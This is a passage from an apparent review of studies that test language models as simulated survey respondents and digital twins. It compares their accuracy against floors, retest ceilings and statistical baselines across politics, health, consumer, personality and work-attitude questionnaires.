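One likely reason is the elicitation method. Wang, Shan and Ku averaged the probabilities that a model gave each option, while the other studies mostly asked for one answer per respondent. Suppose a model gives conservatives a 55 per cent chance of agreeing with a statement and liberals 45 per cent. The average probabilities differ by 10 points. If the model always gives its most likely answer, every simulated conservative agrees and every simulated liberal disagrees, a gap of 100 points. Chen and colleagues found exaggeration even when the models stated distributions, so the elicitation method can't be the whole explanation, although the small samples weaken that part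 of their evidence.

The results also differ because the studies chose their comparisons differently. Wang, Shan and Ku kept only pairs of groups that clearly differed by at least 5 points in the human data. Chen and colleagues included groupings that make almost no difference among real people, so almost any difference a model produces there is an exaggeration.

The models' accuracy also depended on the subject of the question. In the Pew survey, the median model reproduced 76 per cent of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as their savings and debts, but only 22 per cent of the differences in their attitudes. A logistic regression given the same information reproduced 92 and 77 per cent, so attitudes were predictable, though somewhat less so than circumstances. The models did worst on differences in attitude between religious groups. Catholics were 34 points more likely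 than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate retirement income, and seven models got the direction of this difference wrong.

### Changing the order of the options

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the single answers depended on details that should make no difference. Reversing the order of the options changed 9.8 per cent of Sonnet's answers to the American questions and 10.8 per cent of Haiku's. Rewriting the persona from a list into a sentence changed about 9 per cent. Repeating the same prompt changed only 1.1 per cent of Sonnet's answers and 2.6 per cent of Haiku's, so randomness in the models explains little of these changes. On the world values questions, reversing the options changed 14.3 per cent of Sonnet's answers and 22.6 per cent of Haiku's.

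These changes are large enough to affect the comparison with the floors. Reversing the options raised Haiku's accuracy on the American questions from 58.7 to 60.6 per cent, which is above the lookup's 58.9 but below the regression's 62.2. Reordering the details in a persona can have an even larger effect. Shor and colleagues found that it could move estimates of public opinion by ten points or more.

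### Two surveys as a test of domains

Chen and colleagues conclude that both failures hold across domains, because all four models showed them in both surveys. In individual prediction, the models tied with the lookup and lost slightly to the regression in one survey, and lost to both in the other. These results are good evidence that the problem isn't peculiar to one survey, but weaker evidence about subject matter, because each "domain" is a whole survey and the two surveys differ in several other ways.

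The American survey covers one country, and its questions have two to four options. The world-values survey covers 63 countries, and most of its questions have ten options. Only the American personas include politics. The shorter world-values personas can't alone explain why the models did worse than the lookup on that survey, because the lookup had no extra details about the respondents. Scores that give credit for near misses show that the long scales explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the lookup learns from the data how people in each country answer each question, while the models have to rely on their training for this.

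Each survey also covers several subjects, and the accuracy figures pool all of its questions. They cannot show whether a model predicts views about God better than views about corruption, or happiness better than views about abortion. The surveys also include political questions, such as those on abortion, gun permits, immigration and the role of government. To isolate the effect of subject matter, a researcher would need to ask people in one country about different subjects, using the same persona details and number of answer options.

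Chen and colleagues limit their claims to these surveys and to personas made from demographic details. They note that richer personas, worked examples or further training might give better results, and that survey answers are stated opinions, not behaviour. They also argue that larger models do not solve either problem. Sonnet's median exaggeration was larger than Haiku's in both surveys. However, the larger model in each family was more accurate on world values, by about seven points when giving single answers. Wang, Shan and Ku likewise found that larger models reproduced more of the real group differences, but their best models reproduced only about 60 per cent of the differences in the Pew survey, compared with 82 per cent for the regression.

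## New questions sent in by researchers and pollsters

Newly written survey questions, like the questions about books, have no published results that a model could have memorised. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, ran a test with such questions in December 2025. It invited pollsters and market researchers to send in questions, put them to 2,000 US adults, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simulate each adult's answers. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports that the simulated answers were inaccurate on politics and worse on other subjects.

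Verasight would lose business if simulated respondents worked well, so its verdict needs independent support. The Pew Research Center, a non-profit, provides some. According to Wang, Shan and Ku, Pew gave a model the profile and earlier answers of each member of a survey panel, then had it complete new questionnaires as that person. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the simulated panel estimated the public mood poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

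### What new questions protect against

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, simulated real people using their answers to more than 500 questions. In a widely published experiment, the simulated people showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, but they did not reproduce it in a newly designed experiment. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the published result from its training text.

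New questions rule out memorised results, but some subjects are still more familiar than others. Verasight's survey included a question about interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park. Probably no pollster had asked that before, but there are thousands of published polls about Donald Trump, and a model can use them to guess who would want to go. There is much less published data on, say, how often people switch off their phones to relax.

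### The results in six categories

The persona prompt gave each respondent's age, sex, race, education, income, state, ideology, party and 2024 presidential vote. The main analysis covers 52 single-answer questions, with 305 answer options in total, in six categories: politics, health care, life, education, tech and society.

Morris and Leff scored the model by mean absolute error. For each option, they took the gap between the percentage of people who chose it and the percentage of simulated respondents who did, then averaged the gaps. The average was 14.5 percentage points overall. Politics had the lowest error, at 12.1 points, and health care the highest, at 23.4.

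| Low-error questions | Error (points) | High-error questions | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable | 2.5 | Whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones | 33 |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 | Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 |
| Interest in visiting "Trump Land" | 3.8 | Whether workers who know AI are less likely to lose their jobs | 29 |
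| Who is responsible for the war in Ukraine | 5.3 | How customer service is changing | 27 |

Morris and Leff give two reasons for the pattern. People discuss politics constantly in public, so the model's training data contains a lot about who holds which view. Political answers also follow party and demographics closely, whereas experiences and habits vary widely among people who match on both.

The second reason explains errors about individuals better than errors about the whole population, because a simulation can match the percentage of a group that gave each answer without knowing who gave which one. But GPT-5.2 gave a best guess for each person, and when the persona contains nothing useful, that guess is the same for everyone, so the percentages can be wrong too.

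This happened on a question about how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market. All the simulated respondents answered "somewhat important", which was also the most common answer among real people, though only 43 per cent of them gave it. Verasight's companion page of the same title gives full results for this question and two others.

The model failed in a different way on a health question, which asked how often in the last six months it had been easy to get the care, tests or treatment the respondent needed. The most common real answer was "always", at 43 per cent, but the model never gave it, even though answers were clearly linked to age. Among people under 30, 27 per cent said "always", compared with 67 per cent of those aged 65 or over.

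The model's answers depended heavily on income instead of age, which was also in the persona and was a much more useful detail. Every simulated respondent earning under $50,000 answered "sometimes", while 96 per cent of those earning over $150,000 answered "usually". Among real people, 73 per cent of the lower income group and 84 per cent of the higher one said "always" or "usually".

### How the number of options affects the error

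Mean absolute error depends on the number of options as well as on how well the answers match. If a question has $k$ options and the total variation distance is TV, the error in percentage points is

$$\text{mean absolute error}=\frac{200\times\mathrm{TV}}{k}$$

The same mismatch therefore looks smaller on a question with more options. The distances below, calculated from Verasight's percentages for the three questions with full results, show how large this effect is.

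| Question | Options | Mean absolute error (points) | Model's distance | Distance of equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people unplug from all devices | 7 | 14 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Importance of a degree | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Ease of getting health care | 4 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The model's answers were about equally far from the real ones on unplugging and on health care, but the mean error per option is almost twice as large for health care. Two of the seven options for unplugging, "other" and "I would rather not say", were easy to predict because almost nobody chose them, which lowered the mean. The mean error on a seven-option question also can't exceed 28.6 points, even if the simulated and real answers don't overlap at all, so the error on unplugging could not have been as large as on the two worst questions in the survey.

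Differences in the number of answer options may explain some of the gap between politics and health care. If the health questions averaged four options and the political ones eight, the simulated answers would be about equally far from the real ones in both categories. That is an extreme case, but a smaller difference in the same direction would account for part of the gap.

The formula also converts the whole survey's error to the scale used for other benchmarks. With 305 options over 52 questions, an error of 14.5 points means an average distance of about 0.43. Jang and colleagues found 0.46 when they tallied GPT-4o's single answers to OpinionQA questions, and less than half that when they asked the model for the whole distribution. Much of Verasight's error may therefore come from how it elicited answers. Giving every option an equal share was also more accurate than the model on all three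 questions in the table.

Morris and Leff suggest that the model spreads its answers too evenly when it is uncertain. Their evidence is that when the real share of an option rises by one point, the simulated share rises by only 0.82 points on average. But such a slope can fall below 1 just because the predictions are inaccurate. On the three published questions, the slope is about 1, but the simulated shares vary more than twice as much as the real ones, so the model's answers to those questions were too concentrated.

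### Questions that allow several answers

Some of the submitted questions let people tick as many options as they liked. One asked which animals the respondent could defeat unarmed, with options including a rat, a large dog, a gorilla and a velociraptor. The model did so badly on these questions that Morris and Leff left them out of the main analysis, so the average error of 14.5 points excludes the worst results.

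The simulated respondents usually ticked only one or two options, and sometimes ticked "none of the above" along with something else. No simulated respondent chose 24 of the 77 options (31 per cent), though real people often did. Four of these options were each ticked by more than 30 per cent of real people, including one ticked by 40 per cent.

A model could produce this result by making its best guess about each person. If 40 per cent of people tick an option and the persona doesn't indicate which ones, a model that always guesses this way will never tick it. Asking the model for the probability that a person ticks each option would avoid this problem, though the probabilities could still be wrong. Morris and Leff advise against using models for such questions at all.

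### Coffee and coffee brands

A few months earlier, in September 2025, Verasight asked 1,519 US adults about their coffee habits, the brands they knew and some invented drinks, and had GPT-5 answer the same questions. *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior* (Morris and Leff, 2025) reports a mean error of 19.8 points.

The model was most accurate on awareness of famous brands. All the simulated respondents had heard of Starbucks and Dunkin', compared with 91 and 87 per cent of real people. The model overestimated awareness of Peet's Coffee, a smaller chain, by 25.5 percentage points.

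The model was further off on behaviour. Fifty-six per cent of people drink coffee at least once a day, compared with 91 per cent of the simulated respondents. Seventeen per cent of people never drink it, an answer the model never gave. Forty-seven per cent of people had bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year, compared with 92 per cent of the simulated respondents. Making the best guess about each person can't explain that last error, because the best guess is "no" for anyone whose chance of having bought coffee there is 50 per cent or less. The model must therefore have overestimated how many people go to Dunkin'.

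The six autumn drinks were invented, so there were no earlier sales or polls to draw on. When people ranked them, four were almost tied, with 18 to 21 per cent choosing each. Among the simulated respondents, 66 per cent chose a spiced pumpkin latte called Autumn Ember.

Morris and Leff then added each person's coffee habits to the persona, such as how often they drank lattes, how much they spent in a week and whether they had been to Starbucks in the past month. On a question about how Starbucks' prices compare with those of other chains, the error fell from 20 points to 9. On the invented drinks it fell from 18 to 11, a cut of 39 per cent, although Morris and Leff describe it as half.

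Large errors remained. No simulated respondent said Starbucks' prices were about the same as its rivals', and the share who chose "somewhat higher" was 29 points too large. The model also underestimated how willing people were to recommend each of four brands. Market researchers measure this by subtracting the percentage who give a score of 6 or less out of 10 from the percentage who give 9 or 10, and the simulated figures were too low by 18 points on average.

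### Whether politics is really the easiest subject

Sampling error can't explain the 11-point gap between politics and health care. The standard error of a percentage is at most about 1.1 points with 2,000 respondents and 1.6 with 1,000, the number who answered each of the three published questions. Weighting the sample increases these figures only somewhat.

The choice of questions adds more uncertainty than the choice of people. The 52 questions are split among six categories, an average of fewer than nine each, and some categories may have only a few. Errors on individual questions ranged from 2.5 to 33 points. Based on that range, a rough estimate of the standard error for an average of three questions is about four points. The health-care average may be unusually high partly because of which questions people happened to send in.

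The persona also gave politics an advantage because it stated the person's party, ideology and 2024 vote, but nothing about their health, schooling experiences or use of technology. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, note that party, ideology and vote account for over 95 per cent of the variation in approval of Trump and in which party people plan to vote for in congressional elections. Details about coffee drinking reduced the two coffee errors to 9 and 11 points, both below the political average of 12.1. The coffee test used different questions and an earlier model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that consumer questions are easier when the persona contains relevant information.

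Adding more information to personas did not reliably improve simulated answers to political questions. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) added people's voting records and their opinion of Trump's tariffs to a persona that already included party and ideology. The error was still 11.3 points on a question about whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status. The added details may largely have repeated what party and ideology already implied.

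Verasight also told the model in its prompt that every question was part of a political survey, even the ones about daily life. Together with the political details in the persona, this may have made answers to the non-political questions too partisan. For example, 93 per cent of simulated Democrats said they unplugged from devices at least a few times a month, compared with 53 per cent of simulated Republicans. Among real people, the figures were 49 per cent for Democrats and 57 per cent for Republicans. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports that when the persona included party and ideology, simulated answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's answers. Rerunning Verasight's survey without the political details and framing would show how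 much of the advantage on political questions depends on them.

The error also varies greatly between political questions. Verasight's first test included a new question on whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports that 28 per cent of real people wanted to limit the rules, 43 per cent wanted to keep them and 29 per cent didn't know. The simulated figures were 59, 41 and 0 per cent. The mean error was about 21 points, as large as the average for coffee, whereas the error on Trump's approval rating was about 4 points.

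In June 2026, Morris and colleagues tested 16 political questions with a more elaborate method, in which GPT-5.4 stated a probability for each option. The average error was 6.6 points. It was 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress and 12.8 on how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after the model's training. A question on government health insurance for all had an error of 6.5 points, about the average, so health questions need not be hard when they are about policy. The errors also depend on the number of options. A three-option question on statehood for Washington, DC, had a larger error than the five-option insurance question, at 8.8 points, but a smaller total variation distance, at 0.13 compared with 0.16.

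### Academic studies of diet and shopping

Academic studies disagree about the ranking. Peng and colleagues found a weaker match between simulated and real individuals on political outcomes than on others, but *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) at first seems to support Verasight's ranking. The researchers gave four small models people's personal details and compared the average simulated answer with the real one. The simulated average was off by 88 per cent for diet, 48 per cent for economics and 31 per cent for politics.

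Each subject, however, had only one question, and the three questions used different scales. The political question asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their own politics out of their decisions. The 31 per cent error on it is about 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or 37 per cent of the scale's length. The economic question asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents'. The 48 per cent error on it is 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 6, or 30 per cent of the length, so by this measure the models did slightly worse on politics than on economics. The diet result is still very poor, with daily intake off by roughly 1,560 kilocalories, but the models had to make up everything a person had eaten in a day, which is much harder than choosing from a list.

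Krsteski and colleagues also corrected the simulated averages using real answers from 100 people. The remaining errors were 2 per cent for diet, 7 for economics and 5 for politics. Nearly all of this accuracy came from the real answers, since the simulated ones added only as much precision as three to six more respondents would have.

The best evidence that consumer questions are not inherently hard comes from 57 surveys about personal care products, each with 150 to 400 participants. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), the model described in its own words how likely the simulated person was to buy the product. A program then turned the description into a rating by comparing it with sample statements for each point on the scale. The simulated ratings closely matched the distributions of real answers and put the products in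 nearly the right order. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026), GPT-4o's correlation with the real results was 90.2 per cent of the maximum possible given how consistent people's own answers were.

The method did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity, so a company could more safely use it to choose between products than to decide which customers to target. Tigre and Souto also cite a laptop study in which familiarity seemed to matter, much as it did for Verasight's political questions. GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for extra storage and memory were 64 to 90 per cent of the real figures, but its estimate for a built-in projector, an unusual feature, was about three times the real figure.

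## The same people asked twice: personality, reasoning and prices

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put some of their questions to the same people twice to measure how often people repeat their own answers. Neither SocioBench nor SimBench shows this.

Researchers recruited 2,509 US adults on Prolific in January 2025 and invited them to four surveys over the following weeks. The 2,058 people who finished all four answered 500 questions, 88 of them twice, in just under two and a half hours.

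| Part | Questions | Repeated in the last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | no |
| Personality (19 tests) | 279 | no |
| Cognitive ability (11 tests) | 85 | no |
| Economic preferences (10 tests) | 34 | no |
| Experiments on judgement (16) | 48 | yes |
| Prices | 40 | yes |

The personality tests cover the Big Five traits, anxiety, empathy and reluctance to spend money. The cognitive tests include syllogisms and financial literacy, and the economic tests measure, for instance, how much money a person would share with a stranger. Most of the experiments are classic studies of errors in reasoning. In the pricing study, people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a randomly chosen price. Because the same people answered all of this, the dataset is also useful for comparing domains.

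### From earlier answers to a simulated person

Toubia and colleagues held back the 88 repeated questions and used the other 412 to describe each person. A program combined the questionnaire and the person's replies into a plain-text record of every question, its answer options and the answer chosen. The model received this record and a new question, along with instructions to answer as that person would and stay consistent with the earlier answers. Researchers call this kind of simulated respondent a digital twin.

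The text lists 21 anxiety symptoms, such as shaky hands or a racing heart, and how much each one bothered the person in the past week, without calling anyone anxious. Replacing it with a much shorter summary lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, the small OpenAI model used for the main results, from 71.7 to 68.0 per cent. The other changes Toubia and colleagues tried made little difference. Asking the model to reason first gave 70.4 per cent, training it on 500 of the participants gave 69.6, and the best result from the larger GPT-4.1 was 71.9.

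### How consistent people are

On a yes-or-no question, a prediction is either right or wrong. On other questions, near misses earn partial credit:

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{|\text{predicted answer}-\text{actual answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

A prediction that is two points off on a scale from 1 to 7 therefore scores 67 per cent. Toubia and colleagues averaged the scores within each task, then across the 17 tasks (the 16 experiments and the pricing study). People's second answers scored 81.72 per cent against their first, which is the retest ceiling. The simulated people scored 71.72 per cent and random guessing 59.17. Dividing the model's score by the ceiling gives a normalised accuracy of about 88 per cent.

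People are more consistent on some tasks than on others, and this affects the model's scores. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) examines 68 of the repeated questions individually. The simulated people tended to do worse on the questions that real people answered less consistently, with a correlation of 0.62. Differences in human consistency could therefore account for almost 40 per cent of the question-to-question variation in the model's agreement. A ranking of domains by raw accuracy partly reflects how consistently people answer the questions in each domain.

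The mix of questions also affects the normalised figure. Over those 68 questions, people's agreement with themselves was again about 82 per cent, but the model's agreement with them was 76 per cent, so its normalised accuracy rises to 93 per cent. This calculation leaves out 20 questions, compares the model with people's second answers and gives every question equal weight, whereas the original average gives all 40 pricing decisions together no more weight than an experiment with a single question.

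### Doing better than a constant answer

Normalised accuracy has a more serious weakness, which is that it gives credit for whatever a constant answer would achieve. Suppose a model scores 72 per cent on these tasks. That is 88 per cent of the ceiling. Now suppose that giving everyone the same well-chosen answer would score 65. The useful range runs from 65 to 81.72, and the model has covered only part of it:

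$$\frac{\text{model}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}=\frac{72-65}{81.72-65}=0.42$$

So the same result can appear as 88 per cent or 42 per cent. The 65 is invented, but giving the same answer every time can easily score that high when near misses earn credit. If people's answers were spread evenly over a seven-point scale, always choosing the middle would score 71 per cent.

Peng and colleagues tested something close to a constant answer. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to 19 new studies, which together measured 164 outcomes on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. They gave the model different amounts of information about each person.

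| Information in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 74.8 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic details | 74.6 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9 | 0.00 |

Including hundreds of answers about a person in the prompt raised accuracy by 1.4 points over a prompt with no personal information, and by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points over one with demographics. If people answer these new questions as consistently as they did the original tasks, the full description closed only about a sixth of the gap between the empty prompt's accuracy and the ceiling set by that consistency.

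The correlations show a clearer benefit from the extra information, though 0.20 is still low. They measure whether the model predicted higher answers to a question for the people who gave higher answers. Some studies instead calculate the correlation across questions for each person, which usually produces much larger figures. Nearly everyone rates honesty as more important than power, so a model that predicts the same typical ratings for everyone will correlate well with almost any individual's answers without identifying who cares about power more than others do.

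In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500. They found that the simulated people could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average.

### Reasoning errors and prices

People's answers are much more consistent as a group than individually, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. One experiment asked whether people would take a vaccine that kills 5 per cent of recipients but prevents a flu that kills 10 per cent of patients. In the first round 45.1 per cent refused, and in the second 44.8 per cent did, a difference of 0.3 points. Only 4 per cent of the model's simulated people refused, about 41 points below the human figure.

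In the pricing study, people's average demand curves, which show how many would buy at each price, were also almost identical in the two rounds. An 82 per cent ceiling for individuals would therefore be far too lenient for a company that wants to know total demand. The simulated curve sloped downwards as it should at positive prices, but not when products were free.

On the reasoning tasks, the simulated people mostly failed to match real people because they were too rational or too well informed. In a repeated guessing game, real people chose the best strategy about 30 per cent of the time, while the simulated people always did. Another experiment tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of the simulated people gave the correct figure, 54, whatever number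 they had seen first. The anchor did affect their estimates of the height of the tallest redwood tree.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated these tests with six other models, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Average accuracy over the 17 tasks ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, so none did noticeably better than GPT-4.1 mini. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

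The models differed much more in how many of the 16 experimental effects they reproduced, from 5 to 11. DeepSeek V3-0324 had the highest accuracy but reproduced only 7 effects, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 with slightly lower accuracy. Individual accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a model will reproduce experimental effects.

### Predicting personality

Zhang and Ma also reversed the task by removing the 44 Big Five questions from the description and having four models predict the answers from other information about the person. Predictions were best when the models received everything else, but a selection of measures closely related to the Big Five worked nearly as well. Demographics alone did much worse, as did the answers to the experiments and the pricing study. The relevance of the details in the persona mattered more than their number, as with the coffee questions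 in Verasight's survey.

Better predictions did not make the simulated questionnaires equivalent to the real ones. In a personality test, answers to questions about the same trait should be related, so that people who call themselves inventive also tend to say they have an active imagination. Zhang and Ma measured how strongly the answers to each question were related to the answers to other questions on the same trait, for both people and models. More than half of the questions differed significantly between the two, often because the models' answers were too strongly related. A real and a simulated person can therefore have the same openness score even though the answers behind it are related in different ways. Zhang and Ma advise against treating the two scores as interchangeable.

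### Interviews instead of questionnaires

An earlier study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), popularized the idea of judging simulated people against how consistently the real people answer when retested. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. GPT-4o then received each person's whole transcript and answered surveys as that person. The participants took the same surveys themselves, then retook them two weeks later.

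On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, the simulated people chose the same option as the real ones 68.85 per cent of the time, and the real people repeated their own choice 81.25 per cent of the time when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the widely quoted 85 per cent. The normalised results were 0.80 for the Big Five personality traits and 0.66 for five economic games played for real money. These are ratios of correlations, so they are not directly comparable with the 85 per cent.

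A 2026 revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and makes the three domains easier to compare by adding floors, the scores from giving every participant the same answer. That answer is the most common one for the survey questions and the sample average for traits and games. The table converts errors on traits and games to accuracy with the formula from Twin-2K-500, but counts only exact matches on the survey questions.

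| Accuracy (%) | Survey questions | Big Five traits | Economic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 59.3 | 84 | 72 |
| Persona from demographics | 60.4 | 84 | 73 |
| Persona from interview | 69.4 | 86 | 72 |
| Persona from interview and surveys | 72.8 | 88 | 71 |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5 | 93 | 79 |

Each subject needs its own ceiling, because an accuracy of 79 per cent would equal people's own consistency in the games but would be worse on personality than predicting the average person every time. Trait scores are steadier partly because each averages eight to ten questions, so slips on single questions tend to cancel out.

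The richest persona covers 67 per cent of the distance from floor to ceiling on the survey questions and 51 per cent on personality, but falls slightly below the floor on the games. As a share of the ceiling, its scores look about equal, at 92 per cent on the survey questions, 95 per cent on personality and 90 per cent on the games. Demographics alone reach 76 per cent of the ceiling on the survey questions, barely better than the constant answer.

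Even that floor is too lenient a test for the games. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' own answers, and it reached 76 per cent by giving nearly everyone the same answer. No prompted persona did as well. On personality, the correlations hid a similar problem. The demographic personas correlated at 0.73 with people's trait profiles, but their average error was the same as if they had predicted the sample average for everyone.

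Interviews helped most where they contained the relevant facts. They directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. They were more useful than earlier survey answers for questions on work, religion and well-being, and less useful for questions on attitudes. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after they had collected the data and done the initial analysis.

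### What a second answer measures

Retest agreement is an imperfect measure of how predictable people are, because it falls when people change their minds between the two surveys, even if both answers were accurate when given. It also rises when people remember and repeat their first answers, even though their opinions are no firmer. Toubia and colleagues put everyone in the same experimental condition both times, which makes the answers comparable but also lets people repeat answers they remember.

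Retest agreement is not a strict upper limit either. If a person answers yes to a question 80 per cent of the time, depending on mood, two of their answers will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be 118 per cent (80 divided by 68). A model can exceed retest agreement because it has to predict only one answer that varies, while a retest compares two.

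The interval between surveys also affects normalised accuracy, because people tend to repeat fewer of their answers after a longer gap. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time, and people repeat 80 per cent of their answers after two weeks but 70 per cent after two years. Its normalised accuracy would be 75 per cent against the first retest and 86 per cent against the second. Park and colleagues compared people's consistency over two weeks on 131 of their questions with published reliability estimates from surveys two years apart. People were more consistent over two weeks on 108 of them. The interval also varied within Twin-2K-500. The last survey opened about four weeks after the first and two weeks after the third, so some experiments had twice as long a gap as the pricing study.

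*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* applies the retest to simulated people. The usual remedies for personas that follow party lines too closely, such as more random sampling or an instruction to be diverse, work by making each simulated person less consistent. The study measures consistency with the same ratio as eta squared, treating each person as a separate group. The ratio is 1 when people differ from one another but each always gives the same answer. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the existing methods reached 33 to 59 per cent of the human value. That value came from Americans who answered the same 14 questions twice, ten days apart.

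The proposed method gives each simulated person lasting individual traits. A program randomly draws how closely the person follows politics, how important each of six broad values is to them, and on which issues they disagree with their party. It then raises the probability of each person's most likely answers and adjusts the totals to match published poll results. This raised consistency to 95 per cent of the human level. Over the ten days, real people moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1 per cent of cases, compared with 7.4 per cent for the new simulated people and 15 to 18 per cent under the existing methods.

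Simulated people can also be too consistent. With Google's Gemma 4, the same method produced people who changed sides only 0.4 per cent of the time, so a simulated panel would show almost none of the movement found in a real one. For a second survey, the human reference came from people interviewed two years apart. Their answers include more real change and are easier for a simulated person to match, so the study treats its human figures as lower bounds. All three of its surveys are about American politics, so they provide no ceiling for health, personality or consumer taste.

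## Work attitudes in Lithuania: whole questionnaires instead of single questions

A simulated person can have the right overall score without answers that fit together as a real person's would, as Zhang and Ma found for personality. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) present a benchmark that focuses on this problem. They had 37 models complete a questionnaire that 263 Lithuanian employees had already answered. Its 68 questions cover attitudes to change at work (18 questions), work engagement, or how energetic and absorbed people feel in their jobs (17), people's own performance (18), and how engaged they are with the changes themselves (15).

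### Why a scale asks several questions

One of the 18 questions on change asks whether "I don't like changes" is true of the respondent. The answer depends on the person's attitude, but also on things like how they read the sentence or what happened at work that morning. Averaging many questions about the same attitude cancels out much of this noise. Some statements favour change and others oppose it, so researchers reverse the scores for the opposing statements. Otherwise, a person who agreed with everything would appear to strongly favour change.

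Averaging only works if the questions measure the same thing, in which case people's answers to them should be related. Psychologists summarise this with a figure called Cronbach's alpha. If $k$ questions vary equally and have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, it is

$$\alpha=\frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

The 18 questions on change have an alpha of 0.92, which by this formula implies an average correlation of about 0.39. One question would have a reliability of 0.39, and three would reach 0.66.

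A simulation can match the answer distribution of every question and still get these relationships wrong. Suppose half of all employees like change and agree with two statements in favour of it, while the other half reject both. A simulation that decides each answer by a separate coin toss also produces 50 per cent agreement with each statement. But half of its employees agree with one statement and reject the other, which no real employee does. Over 18 questions, nearly all the simulated employees would have a middling attitude, and a researcher would find no link between attitudes to change and anything else.

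### The simulated employees

Each model simulated the same 100 employees. The persona prompt, in Lithuanian, gave details such as age, sex, education, managerial role, sector and time in the job, and the employee's own ratings of how much their organisation was changing and how relevant the changes were to them. The model answered all 68 questions in one reply, so it could keep later answers consistent with earlier ones. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split the questionnaire into 12 separate prompts for five of the models, all five models' answers changed by more than random variation would explain.

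The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, date from the first half of 2026 and are no longer the latest. Memorised questionnaires are unlikely to explain the scores, because no model could reproduce the Lithuanian wording of more than 4.7 per cent of the questions, and how much a model reproduced was unrelated to its score. However, the models' training data may well have included text about the English originals.

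### Six tests and one score

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the simulated and real answers in six ways. Five of them count towards a total between 0 and 1, with the weights shown here.

- **Distribution (25 per cent).** How closely the shares choosing each option match, averaged over the 68 questions.
- **Correlation (25 per cent).** Whether the same pairs of questions go together. The 68 questions form 2,278 pairs, and the score is the correlation between the simulated and the real figures for those pairs.
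- **Reliability (20 per cent).** How close the simulated alpha for the 18 questions on change is to the human one. Too high an alpha costs as much as too low a one, because people are not perfectly consistent.
- **Indirect effect (20 per cent).** Among the real employees, those with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their performance higher. Multiplying the strengths of the two links (0.42 × 0.39) gives an indirect effect of 0.16. The score falls as the simulated effect moves away from this, reaching zero when it is off by 0.5.
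- **Group differences (10 per cent).** Whether contrasts such as managers against other staff have the right direction and, on average, the right size.

The sixth test compares how the questions cluster in the models' answers with how they cluster in people's answers. It doesn't count toward the total because a high raw score can be due to chance. On the engagement questions, the models' clusters had an average similarity of 0.86 to the human ones, but randomly shuffling the question labels still gave 0.76. The performance questions provided better evidence of a match, since similarity was 0.83 and fell to 0.37 after shuffling.

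### A floor without a language model

One of the two highest-scoring floors in the study is a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces both the distributions and the correlations in a set of answers. It first records how many people chose each option and how strongly each pair of questions is related. To create a new respondent, it draws 68 numbers $z_1,\dots,z_{68}$ from bell curves that have those correlations, then turns each number into an answer:

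$$x_j=F_j^{-1}(\Phi(z_j))$$

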